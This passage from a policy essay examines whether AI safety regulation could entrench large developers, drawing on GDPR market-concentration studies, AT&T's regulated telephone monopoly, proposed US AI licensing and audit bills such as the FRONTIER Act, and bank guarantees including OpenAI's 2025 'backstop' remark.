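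The American laws passed so far look cheap for the big developers. California's SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and review it every year, report on each new model before release, disclose serious incidents within 15 days and give employees a confidential way to raise concerns, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* It dropped the annual outside audits in the vetoed SB 1047, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the states' stricter proposals failed while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written their own safety frameworks, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes.

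A law that copies existing practice adds almost no cost for a company that already follows that practice, while a company that doesn't must pay the full cost of complying. This is very close to Salop and Scheffman's product standard. But if complying costs little, the first company gains only a small advantage. The penalties are also small relative to a large company's revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation in California, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes, and $3 million for repeat violations under New York's similar RAISE Act.

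### What happened when Europe regulated personal data

People who share Dickinson's distrust of special laws for new technology often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Most websites use outside suppliers to sell advertisements, count visitors or host video, and many of these suppliers receive visitors' personal data. The law made using these suppliers riskier, and researchers could see which ones websites dropped.

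Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned the home pages of 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made their browser appear to be in France. A week after the law took effect, the average site used 12.4 suppliers, down from 14.5. To measure concentration they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the results, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The index rose from 146 to 171, or 17 per cent, and among advertising suppliers it rose by 25 per cent. (The level is low mainly because the measure lumps together many kinds of supplier.)

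Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. Among the remaining suppliers, concentration fell by about 6 per cent. When a site that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's kept only one, it kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time.

By the end of 2018 the index for all suppliers had returned to its level before the law, although advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the law and no comparison group unaffected by it, so they put more weight on the change in the first week. They also note that regulators fined nobody in this trade until the end of 2020. Websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw that others had done so without being fined.

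Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, had data from a longer period before the law. They followed more than 110,000 websites from twelve months before it to six months after, and allowed for the existing trend. They found a much smaller rise in the index, of 1.7 per cent. Google's market share grew by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent because, although Google lost business, its competitors lost relatively more. Its share grew in advertising and visitor statistics and shrank in video. The data came from servers in California and so recorded what websites showed American visitors, whom the law often does not cover. This may explain part of the gap between the two estimates. Peukert and colleagues do not claim that the law caused everything they saw.

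*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) gives some evidence against the entrenchment story. It compared 294 websites, some covered by the law and some not, over 32 months. Both groups used more trackers (software that follows people from site to site) over time, but the covered sites ended up with about four fewer each, or roughly 15 per cent fewer, than the comparison suggested they would otherwise have had. The reduction was significant among trackers from suppliers with a high market share. The entrenchment story would look stronger if the reduction had fallen mainly on small suppliers.

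That result may exaggerate the law's effect. The uncovered sites began with 9 trackers on average, compared with nearly 17 on the covered sites, and then more than doubled their number. Some of that growth may have been catching up. Miller and colleagues' checks supported their comparison, but the estimate fell as low as 1.7 trackers under other ways of dividing the sites. They counted trackers per site, not market shares, so both kinds of finding could be true.

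*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, says only that the law "may have inadvertently increased market concentration", which seems about right. The evidence supports a modest shift towards Google that faded in most of the market. It also suggests a cause other than compliance costs, because websites chose which suppliers to drop. Johnson and colleagues think websites may have preferred large suppliers because they had better products or seemed more likely to follow the law.

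### Exempting small companies

Unlike the GDPR, which has no general exemption for companies with low revenue, SB 53 has a size threshold. Some of its duties apply to every frontier developer, but the heavier ones apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, the same figure used in the proposed federal Great American AI Act. Under a threshold like this, the company with $50 million in revenue from the earlier example pays nothing and the company with $50 billion pays $20 million. On Hviid and Olczak's reasoning, a rule that burdens only the incumbents cannot help them unless it pushes a rival out, and it gives a small advantage to every company below the threshold.

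The rule could still affect smaller companies as they grew. A company that keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit makes about $50 million on revenue of $499 million. Just past the threshold it owes the $20 million and makes about $30 million, and it would need nearly $700 million in revenue to make $50 million again. Its owners might limit its growth or sell to a larger company that already pays. Legislators could avoid most of this by phasing in the duties.

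Investors look ahead, so the burden could matter before a company reaches the threshold, but the effect should be small. If an investor gives a start-up a one-in-ten chance of passing $500 million, the expected cost is $2 million a year, and the company pays only if it succeeds. Investors may worry more that legislators will lower the threshold or add duties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's law lets regulators write further rules themselves, while California's relies on recommendations to the legislature.

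Thresholds based on computing power can come to cover smaller companies without anyone changing them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Computing gets cheaper every year, so much smaller companies will later be able to afford training runs that only the richest can afford today. Ball (2025) makes this objection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* and would rather regulate the company than the model. A revenue threshold can cover too few companies, since a laboratory with billions from investors and hardly any sales could build a dangerous model and escape the heavier duties.

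Customers can also undo an exemption. A hospital that buys AI from a large developer will get used to seeing safety reports, and may ask an exempt supplier for them too. If hospitals behave like the websites in the European studies, some will choose the larger developer.

Openly released models are the most serious complication. Many small companies adapt a large model that a bigger company lets anyone download, rather than training their own from scratch. Ball points out that the developer of such a model often cannot monitor how people use it, and cannot guarantee its safeguards, because anyone with a copy can remove them, frequently with very little computing power. If a law required large developers to do both, they might stop releasing models openly. The small companies would then lose the models they build on, even if the law exempted them, and developers that sell access to closed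 models, as Anthropic does, would gain customers. Ball thinks the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk when he wrote, but that this could change as models become more capable.

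## Licences and protected monopolies: the telephone case

The AI safety laws that American states have passed make it slightly more expensive to compete with the largest developers. A licensing requirement can restrict competition more, because an official may refuse to grant a licence. For much of the twentieth century, such refusals protected the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), whose group of companies, the Bell System, ran the country's long-distance lines and most of its local telephone service. AT&T had opposed regulation for years before deciding that it wanted to be regulated.

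### How AT&T came to want regulation

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and the Bell companies filed more than 600 lawsuits to keep out competitors. After their most important patents expired in 1893 and 1894, independent telephone companies opened in towns that Bell had neglected, and soon in towns that it served badly. *Unnatural Monopoly* (Thierer, 1994) reports that the number of telephones per 1,000 Americans rose from fewer than five in 1895 to 82 in 1910, that more than 3,000 independents were in business soon after 1900, and that they had 51 per cent of the local market by 1907. It also reports that AT&T's average return on investment fell from 46 per cent in the late 1800s to 8 per cent by 1906.

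The competing networks did not connect, so a shopkeeper who wanted to hear from every customer in town might have to rent two telephones. People at the time called this dual service.

Theodore Vail, who had run AT&T in the 1880s, returned as its president in 1907. He bought independent telephone companies and a large holding in Western Union, the telegraph company, and adopted the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". He also dropped the company's old hostility to regulation. In AT&T's annual report for 1910 he wrote that "effective, aggressive competition" could not exist alongside regulation and control. In effect, he was offering to let state commissions supervise AT&T's prices and service if AT&T could be the only telephone company in each place.

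Thierer quotes the historian Robert Garnet, who thought Vail understood that the public would never accept a national monopoly without some form of public control. Years of competition had also weakened the company's finances, and regulation looked better than continued competition. Vail explained his reasons to shareholders in print, while critics of the Civil Aeronautics Board had to infer what the airlines wanted from the Board's decisions.

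His purchases attracted the attention of the Justice Department. In the autumn of 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, negotiated an agreement with the attorney general, James McReynolds, which they set out in a series of letters, according to *Monopolization*, a legal reference chapter. Under this Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T would sell its $30 million of Western Union stock, stop buying competing telephone companies and let the independents connect to its long-distance lines.

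That apparent defeat for AT&T did less for competition than it seemed to. According to Thierer, officials let AT&T go on buying independent systems as long as it sold an equal number of telephones to independent buyers. Suppose Bell and an independent competed in two neighbouring towns, each with 1,000 telephones in each town. If Bell bought the independent's exchange in the first town and sold it the Bell exchange in the second, each company would still have 2,000 telephones, but nobody in either town could choose between them. Access to Bell's long-distance lines also gave the independents less reason to build their own. Meanwhile, many state commissions refused to let a company put up lines where another already operated.

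### Federal control and two Acts of Congress

On 1 August 1918, during the First World War, the federal government took over the telephone industry. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had long wanted the state to own it, and AT&T's executives were nervous. Vail's friend Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union, told him the takeover was his "salvation", because the government could raise his rates. Burleson put Vail in charge of the telephones and accepted the contract AT&T proposed, which included a fee of 4.5 per cent of the telephone companies' gross revenue. Within six months long-distance rates had gone up 20 per cent. By the time the companies got their property back, a year after the takeover, Burleson had approved rate increases worth an estimated $50 million, of which about $42 million went to AT&T.

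These figures come from Thierer, who wrote as an advocate of deregulation. Prices generally were rising by around 15 per cent a year, so part of the rate increase probably covered higher costs. AT&T also had more telephones than all its rivals together, so it would have received most of any general increase. But the higher rates lasted for years after the war, and Thierer puts AT&T's long-distance returns at around 20 per cent through the 1920s.

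The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 exempted mergers between competing telephone companies from competition law if the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then oversaw telephones as well as railways, approved them. Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, treats the Act as the last step in unifying the telephone system. The Communications Act of 1934 moved federal authority over telephones to a new body, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It also required companies to obtain a certificate that the public needed an interstate line before building one. The Bell System's share of the country's telephones had risen from about half in 1907 to roughly four-fifths by 1934, and it stayed near that level until the 1980s.

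### Other people's equipment

AT&T's protection extended to customers' telephones. Its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with regulators, allowed customers to attach only devices that AT&T had supplied. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped on to the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948. In 1955 the FCC sided with AT&T because it found that the cup distorted the speaker's voice and so harmed the service. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 1956, noting that a caller could get the same result by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. It held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

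Thomas Carter sold the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio so that workers on remote oilfields could talk to people on the telephone network. AT&T warned customers that its tariff banned the device. In 1968 the FCC found no evidence that the Carterfone harmed the network and declared the ban unlawful. AT&T then required customers to put a protective device, which AT&T supplied, between its lines and anyone else's equipment. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that rule with published technical standards, under which any manufacturer could register a product.

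AT&T's stated worry was reasonable, since badly made equipment can put dangerous voltages on a line and injure the people who repair it. But AT&T sold telephones and also decided whose telephones were safe, and twenty years passed between the Hush-A-Phone complaint and the Carterfone ruling. A similar delay affected long-distance service. American Heritage, a history magazine, describes how microwave radio let a newcomer carry calls without laying cables across the country. This removed the technical case for a single company, but competitors still had to break the legal monopoly at the FCC. The Bell System lasted until 1984, when AT&T gave up its local companies to settle a federal lawsuit.

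### What the public got in return

The public did get something in return. Dual service ended, and anyone with a telephone could call anyone else. Regulators had AT&T charge the same for a call between two small towns in Montana as for one between New York and Philadelphia, and used long-distance revenue to hold down the price of local service. By the eve of the break-up, 92 per cent of households had a telephone. AT&T's steady profits also paid for Bell Laboratories, where three physicists invented the transistor in 1947.

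Mueller disputes the usual view that regulated monopoly put a telephone in nearly every home. He argues that when Vail talked about universal service in 1907, Vail meant one connected system in which every subscriber could reach every other. The term came to mean affordable service for every household only in the 1970s, and people then read that aim back into the 1934 Act. Mueller also argues that the network grew faster because Bell and the independents refused to connect with each other. Subscribers could call only people on the same network, so each side had a reason to reach new towns before the other. On this account, competition built most of the national network that the monopoly later ran.

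Thierer's figures fit that account. The number of telephones per 1,000 people rose nearly fivefold between 1900 and 1910, but only by about half in the next decade, when local monopolies were spreading. But any new product spreads more slowly once the keenest buyers have it, and the second decade included the First World War. Mueller's argument is also about the early network, and the later subsidies may well have mattered to poor or remote households that no competitor would have served.

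Ending dual service probably did not require a monopoly. A regulator could have ordered the rival companies to connect their local networks. Many countries have since done this, although Mueller notes that it always leads to long arguments over the terms.

### A licence for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself to other computers. He said rules should leave room for start-ups and open-source projects, and he warned against burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. At the same hearing Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked Congress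 to regulate risky uses of AI instead.

Vail and Altman both invited regulation, but they wanted officials to answer different questions. A telephone regulator asked whether the public needed another company, and an incumbent could nearly always argue that it did not. The agency Altman proposed would ask whether a company could develop its model safely, and it could approve any number of applicants. A safety licence can still protect incumbents, but only through its cost, its delays and the discretion of the officials who grant it.

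The economic case for a single AI company is also weaker than it was for a single telephone company. Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025), in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, identify three features that telecommunications shares with technology markets: economies of scale, the cost to customers of switching supplier, and network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join it. Training a frontier model involves economies of scale. But a chatbot is not much more useful to someone whose neighbour has the same one, so Vail's best argument, that everybody should be able to reach everybody, has no close equivalent in AI.

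### Reviews and a shutdown in 2026

Three years after Altman's testimony, the United States still had no licensing law, but senior officials had considered requiring AI models to be approved before release, as the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. Bullock traces this shift in officials' thinking to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of what its Mythos model could do in a cyberattack. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June instead called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test new frontier models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the order as scaled back.

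The export controls on Fable 5 followed ten days later. They barred only foreign nationals, but a company selling to the public online cannot easily check every user's nationality, so Anthropic blocked Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5, for everyone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the administration had given no public explanation. Bullock takes no position on whether the security flaw behind the order was serious enough to justify it. He objects that the problem had apparently caught the government by surprise, and that officials fell back on powers that nobody had designed for AI.

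After that, a company had good reason to treat a voluntary review as nearly compulsory. Outsiders would find it hard to see how much influence the reviews had, because a company waiting for officials looks much the same as one whose model is not ready. When OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model in 2026, no federal licensing law required anyone to publish an application, a decision or a reason.

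### Two bills in the House

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its safety duties fall mainly on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a threshold California also uses. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, these companies would have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, much as they already do in California. They would also have to hire a government-licensed outside evaluator to check that the framework is good enough and that they follow it.

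Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would license the evaluators and receive $100 million a year. Models would not need a licence. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the draft gives no agency a veto over a release and relies on private audits after training.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which covers only the safety rules. LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

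| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any organisation that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register every year and pay a fee; publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an independent auditor every year; send officials regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally |
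| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator, who reports at least every six months on whether its safety measures are adequate |

Registration is less restrictive than a licence. A large developer would have to register to legally train or operate a frontier model, but the bill lists no grounds for officials to refuse a company that files the form and pays the fee.

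Only the evaluators would need a true licence. An applicant would have to give the Commerce Department its test methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose the licence if models it had passed turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. In return, the bill would shield it, but not developers, from liability for a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone.

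These terms give evaluators reasons to be lenient and reasons to be strict. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient under a law passed in Illinois, where companies choose and pay their auditors and the state has little capacity to supervise them. The Cato Institute fears that the Great American AI Act draft would lead evaluators to audit so aggressively that developers restrict their models' output. The threat of losing a licence should discourage leniency, but only if officials notice it.

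Bullock pointed out that the draft did not make clear what would happen if an evaluator judged a company's precautions inadequate and the company carried on anyway. The FRONTIER Act would partly close this gap by requiring the company to respond in writing within 14 days and the evaluator to give an opinion on the response. Companies that skip these steps would face fines of up to $1 million a day. It is less clear that the fines would apply to a company that completes every step and changes nothing, although the bill requires officials to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

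If the danger is imminent, the evaluator must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. Under the bill, the secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending the training, release or internal use of a model, provided there was a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new ones. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

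These would be the only federal orders that could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule would presumably have prevented the use of export controls in June, unless officials had given another reason, such as foreign policy. It would not have guaranteed a prompt public explanation, because the secretary would have to send Congress a copy of a provisional order within three days but would have to publish only final orders, renewals and cancellations. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims.

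The two texts also differ on state laws. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Bullock thought courts would read this to cover more than the existing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so he judged the draft harmful on balance. He would have accepted trading those laws for a federal one. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that trade because it bars states only from imposing their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. It would also let state attorneys general sue to enforce most of the federal duties. But its ban on state rules has no expiry date. If a later administration stopped enforcing the federal rules, states could sue under most of them but could not write stricter ones.

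### Can an approval power help the companies it restrains?

Anthropic lost two products to the June order, so the order was clearly not a favour to the company. But a power that harms a company when officials use it may still make the company's position more secure over several years. AT&T's executives were nervous about federal control in 1918, yet within months it had brought the company higher rates, which remained after federal control ended.

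Delay is the most obvious way this could happen in AI. Suppose a release needs official approval, and approval takes four months. A large developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits. A start-up with $30 million in the bank, costs of $10 million a month and nothing else to sell runs out of money after three months. Investors would know this, so some start-ups would never be founded. An order against a single large company works differently, because its customers are likely to move to another large company. The June order probably helped OpenAI and Google more than it helped new entrants.

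The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the problem of delay because it requires no approval before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would face that problem. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that developers above a computing threshold would have to go through before selling a model. The delay under such a law would depend heavily on whether officials had a deadline and whether a model could go on sale if they missed it.

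The FRONTIER Act's thresholds also favour newcomers. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) quotes Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, as saying that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which should ease one of investors' worries. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could still escape the heavier duties, as it could in California, but an emergency order could stop it.

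Incumbents could gain more from the choice of tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a proposal for federal oversight on the grounds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under the proposal, the federal testing centre would work out the methods later with the firms being measured. The companies have most of the expertise, so it would be foolish to exclude them. But a test that suits the way OpenAI or Anthropic builds models could fail a safe model that a newcomer builds differently, much as AT&T's rules barred the Carterfone. The FCC eventually published a standard that any manufacturer could try to meet. An AI regulator could likewise publish its tests and let outsiders challenge them, though it would have to keep some biological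 and cyber tests secret because the questions could help an attacker.

A shortage of evaluators might also matter. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that grows into the top tier has 90 days to hire one. If the department has licensed only three, and all three have long contracts with the existing top-tier companies, the newcomer could break the law because no evaluator had time to take it on. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this, because the bill requires a yearly report to Congress on the number of evaluators, their capacity and any barriers to entering the business.

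Smaller companies that build products on a large developer's model would be the most exposed to an emergency order. Unless it provided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. A start-up that had downloaded its own copy might therefore escape the order, but one that rented the model over the internet would lose its product at the same time as the developer.

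## Guarantees and rescues: the banking case

State commissions protected AT&T by refusing to license its competitors. A government can also favour a company by backing its debts, because lenders then charge that company less than they charge its rivals. American banks have had this kind of support for most of a century. Such support matters to AI developers because they are promising to pay for data centres with money they have not yet earned.

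### What a guarantee is worth to a borrower

An explicit guarantee is written into law. An implicit one is only a belief among lenders, and it can survive official denials.

Suppose lenders can earn 4 per cent a year by lending to the US government, and an AI company wants to borrow $100 billion. The lenders think the company has a 2 per cent chance of going bankrupt in any year, and that they would lose half their money if it did. They therefore expect to lose 1 per cent a year, and charge about 5 per cent interest. If they come to believe there is a 50 per cent chance that the government would repay them in full after a bankruptcy, their expected loss halves and they charge about 4.5 per cent, which saves the company $500 million a year. A written government guarantee of the whole debt would save it about $1 billion a year.

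The government has spent nothing so far. But if the lenders are right, it now has a 1 per cent chance each year of paying out $50 billion. That averages $500 million a year, the same amount the company saves. The cost isn't in any budget because nobody has promised to pay it.

A guarantee also lets a company borrow more. If lenders will cover 60 per cent of a $10 billion data centre, the company has to find the other $4 billion itself. If a guarantee persuades them to cover 90 per cent, the same $4 billion is enough for four data centres, while a rival without the guarantee can build only one.

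According to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2014), creditors who do not expect to bear a bank's losses pay less attention to risk, so the bank borrows more and moves into riskier business. It may also grow larger than is efficient, since a large bank is more likely to be worth rescuing.

### Deposit insurance, which the big banks opposed

The history of American deposit insurance, an explicit guarantee that the government set up in 1933, shows that the largest firms do not always want guarantees the most.

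In 1914 the United States had 27,349 banks, and 95 per cent of them had no branches, mostly because state laws prevented it. Calomiris and Haber (2013), in *Interest Groups and the Glass-Steagall Act*, explain that these single-office banks were fragile because they could not spread their risks across regions. A bank in a farming county lent mostly to local farmers and got into trouble when they did. Depositors who worried about their savings had good reason to move them to a bank with branches. Deposit insurance would remove that reason, so many single-office bankers liked the idea and bankers with branches generally did not.

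Members of Congress introduced 150 bills for federal deposit insurance between 1886 and 1933, according to *The Origins of Federal Deposit Insurance* (Calomiris and White 1994). Meanwhile, eight states set up their own schemes, all of which collapsed in the 1920s. Farm prices had fallen everywhere, but Calomiris and White found that the insured banks had also taken more risk. These banks had multiplied during the wartime farm boom with little capital of their own, and when they failed, they had less to repay depositors with than other banks did.

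By 1933, more than 9,100 banks had suspended business in three years, yet the opponents of federal deposit insurance looked stronger than its supporters. The opponents included President Roosevelt, his treasury secretary, the American Bankers Association and Senator Carter Glass, who led on banking law in the Senate. The association's president complained that insurance would move money from big banks, which held most of the deposits, to small ones, which had most of the losses. Every bank would pay the same rate, however risky it was.

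Henry Steagall, an Alabama congressman who chaired the House banking committee, refused to accept any banking bill without deposit insurance. Senator Carter Glass wanted to separate ordinary banking from dealing in securities, and eventually accepted insurance to get it. The American Bankers Association urged its members to telegraph Roosevelt and ask for a veto, but he signed the bill. The temporary scheme that began in January 1934 covered up to $2,500 for each depositor. It fully protected 97 per cent of depositors but covered only 24 per cent of the money on deposit.

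The small banks gained from the law for decades. Once deposits were equally safe everywhere, voters had little reason to demand banks with branches, and only four states relaxed their branching laws between 1939 and 1979. Calomiris and Haber accept that the system was stable, but they say it raised the cost of credit for households and small businesses because banks hardly competed for borrowers.

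Calomiris's two accounts differ on who was responsible for deposit insurance. With Haber, he attributes it to lobbying by single-office bankers. With White, he gives more credit to Steagall and his allies, who won over a public that had just lost its savings. Some small banks had even opposed earlier plans because they feared having to join the Federal Reserve and follow its rules. The account with White is more convincing, because lobbying alone cannot explain why the bill passed when small banks were at their weakest.

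On either account, the banks that depositors would otherwise have left gained the most. If the government offered every AI developer a guarantee on the same terms, it would be worth most to the developer that lenders trusted least, which could be a start-up or a very large company with enormous bills.

### The rescue of October 2008

The 2008 rescue began with the largest firms. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, banks became reluctant to lend even to one another. On 3 October Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, with up to $700 billion to spend. Ten days later Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary, called the heads of nine financial institutions to Washington and told them to accept a combined $125 billion in government capital. *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), an audit by the programme's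 special inspector general (SIGTARP), reports that the nine together held about three-quarters of the assets of American-owned banks.

Officials wanted all nine to take the money so that nobody could tell which ones needed it. Under talking points drafted by the Treasury, Paulson was to warn any reluctant executive that "your regulator will require it anyway". Paulson told the auditors that he would have made this clear if necessary, and one of the bankers said he had felt he had no choice. In a public radio interview (WVIA 2008), a reporter who had covered the meeting said officials had asked the banks to take money even if they thought they did not need it. The interviewer gave Wells Fargo as an example of a bank that might have needed persuading.

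This is decent evidence that some banks did not want the money. But a bank has good reason to say so afterwards, since admitting that it needed help could frighten its creditors. Paulson publicly called all nine healthy, although he privately worried that one might fail. Citigroup and Bank of America each needed another $20 billion within months.

When the government offered capital to other banks, about 80 per cent of the eligible public firms applied, and those that did not were generally the best capitalised. *The Politics of Government Investment* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) also cites research by Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales, who argued that the first recipients gained substantially from a rescue they had not asked for.

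### Who got the money afterwards

Duchin and Sosyura studied 537 public firms to see whether political connections affected the government's investment decisions. They excluded the first nine investments, which a bank's importance to the whole economy could have explained. Among the others, a bank was 9.1 percentage points more likely to win approval if one of its directors had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator, and 6.3 points more likely if its headquarters were in the district of a member of the House Financial Services Committee. Both comparisons account for the bank's size and financial condition.

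Connected recipients performed worse after the rescue than unconnected ones, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that connections helped the government choose well by giving officials better information about the banks. The returns of the best-connected 25% of recipients fell by 1.4 percentage points a quarter relative to the least-connected 25%, although the two groups had performed similarly before. Connections that had lapsed, such as a director who had left before the crisis, had little effect on approval. Some unmeasured difference between the banks could still be responsible, but favouritism is the simplest explanation.

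The money may still have done some good. Li (2013) also found that politics influenced who received it, but concluded that it significantly increased bank lending. Duchin and Sosyura, however, found little effect on the amount of new credit and a significant increase in the risks recipients took, in related work that became *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2011).

*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) found that the lenders that lobbied hardest on mortgage rules before the crisis made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes and expanded faster between 2000 and 2007. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in the areas where those lenders had grown fastest. The lenders' shares did unusually badly when Lehman collapsed and unusually well when the government announced the rescue, and the lenders were more likely to receive rescue money.

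Much of this lobbying was against stricter rules, so it resembles the corrosive capture that Carpenter and Moss described. Igan and colleagues caution that the lenders may have believed their loans were safe, and that reckless lenders may be more likely to lobby. Even so, lenders that had opposed limits on their risk-taking were more likely to have taxpayers share their losses.

### Two estimates of the subsidy

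In 2014 the IMF estimated that the belief in future rescues had given the largest American banks an implicit subsidy of $15 billion to $70 billion in 2011–12. It estimated their borrowing advantage in 2013 at 0.15 percentage points or more, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 points for large banks in the euro area.

*Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, came to a much less definite conclusion. It used 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013 to compare borrowing costs for a bank with $1 trillion in assets and an equally risky bank with $10 billion. The larger bank borrowed more cheaply in all 42 models in 2008 and 2009, but paid more in over half of them from 2011 to 2013.

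Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. The IMF distrusted simple comparisons of bond yields, because large and small banks differ in many ways, and preferred two indirect measures. One uses credit ratings, which include an allowance for government support. The other compares the risk of default implied by a bank's share price with the market price of insuring its debt. GAO used bond yields, with many adjustments for differences between banks, and objected that ratings are only an indirect guide to what a bank pays.

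GAO also asked what would have happened in 2010 to 2013 if banks had been as risky as they were during the crisis. In that scenario, larger banks seemed to have an advantage again. That makes sense, because a promise of rescue is worth little while nobody expects a failure. So even if an AI company's borrowing costs in a good year show no sign that lenders expect a state rescue, they may still expect one.

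### OpenAI and the "backstop"

At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, discussed how to pay for chips and data centres. As quoted by KION, a Californian broadcaster, she said that a government guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" and increase the amount a company could borrow. These are the two benefits in the data-centre example above. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that when the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop, she replied, "Exactly."

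Friar withdrew the remark the same day, saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She clarified that American strength in technology depended on industrial capacity, with government and the private sector "playing their part" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres.

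On 27 October, OpenAI's head of global affairs had already written to the White House science office about AI infrastructure (Lehane, 2025). He asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of data-centre supplies such as transformers and electrical steel. He did not ask the government to guarantee OpenAI's own debts.

Lehane did ask the science office to work with Congress on extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, which would help OpenAI much more directly. He wrote that this would "lower the effective cost of capital", which is what Friar thought a guarantee would do. The credit originally covered 25 per cent of a chip factory's cost. At that rate, $400 billion of data centres could bring OpenAI and its partners up to $100 billion in credits if all of it qualified. A tax credit is more open than an implicit guarantee, since Congress has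 to vote for it and any builder can claim it, though the companies that build the most would receive the most.

Some legislators thought OpenAI wanted more than a tax credit. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the company that it seemed to be laying the groundwork for government guarantees. A letter to the White House published by the Senate Banking Committee suggested that OpenAI might be entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have to rescue it. Some critics saw the same motive in the company's later offer of shares to the government. Friar's answer shows that she, as OpenAI's finance chief, had at least thought about a guarantee. But it is weak evidence of a plan to become too big to fail, because a company trying to create an implicit guarantee would do better not to mention it on stage.

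### The bills the companies have promised to pay

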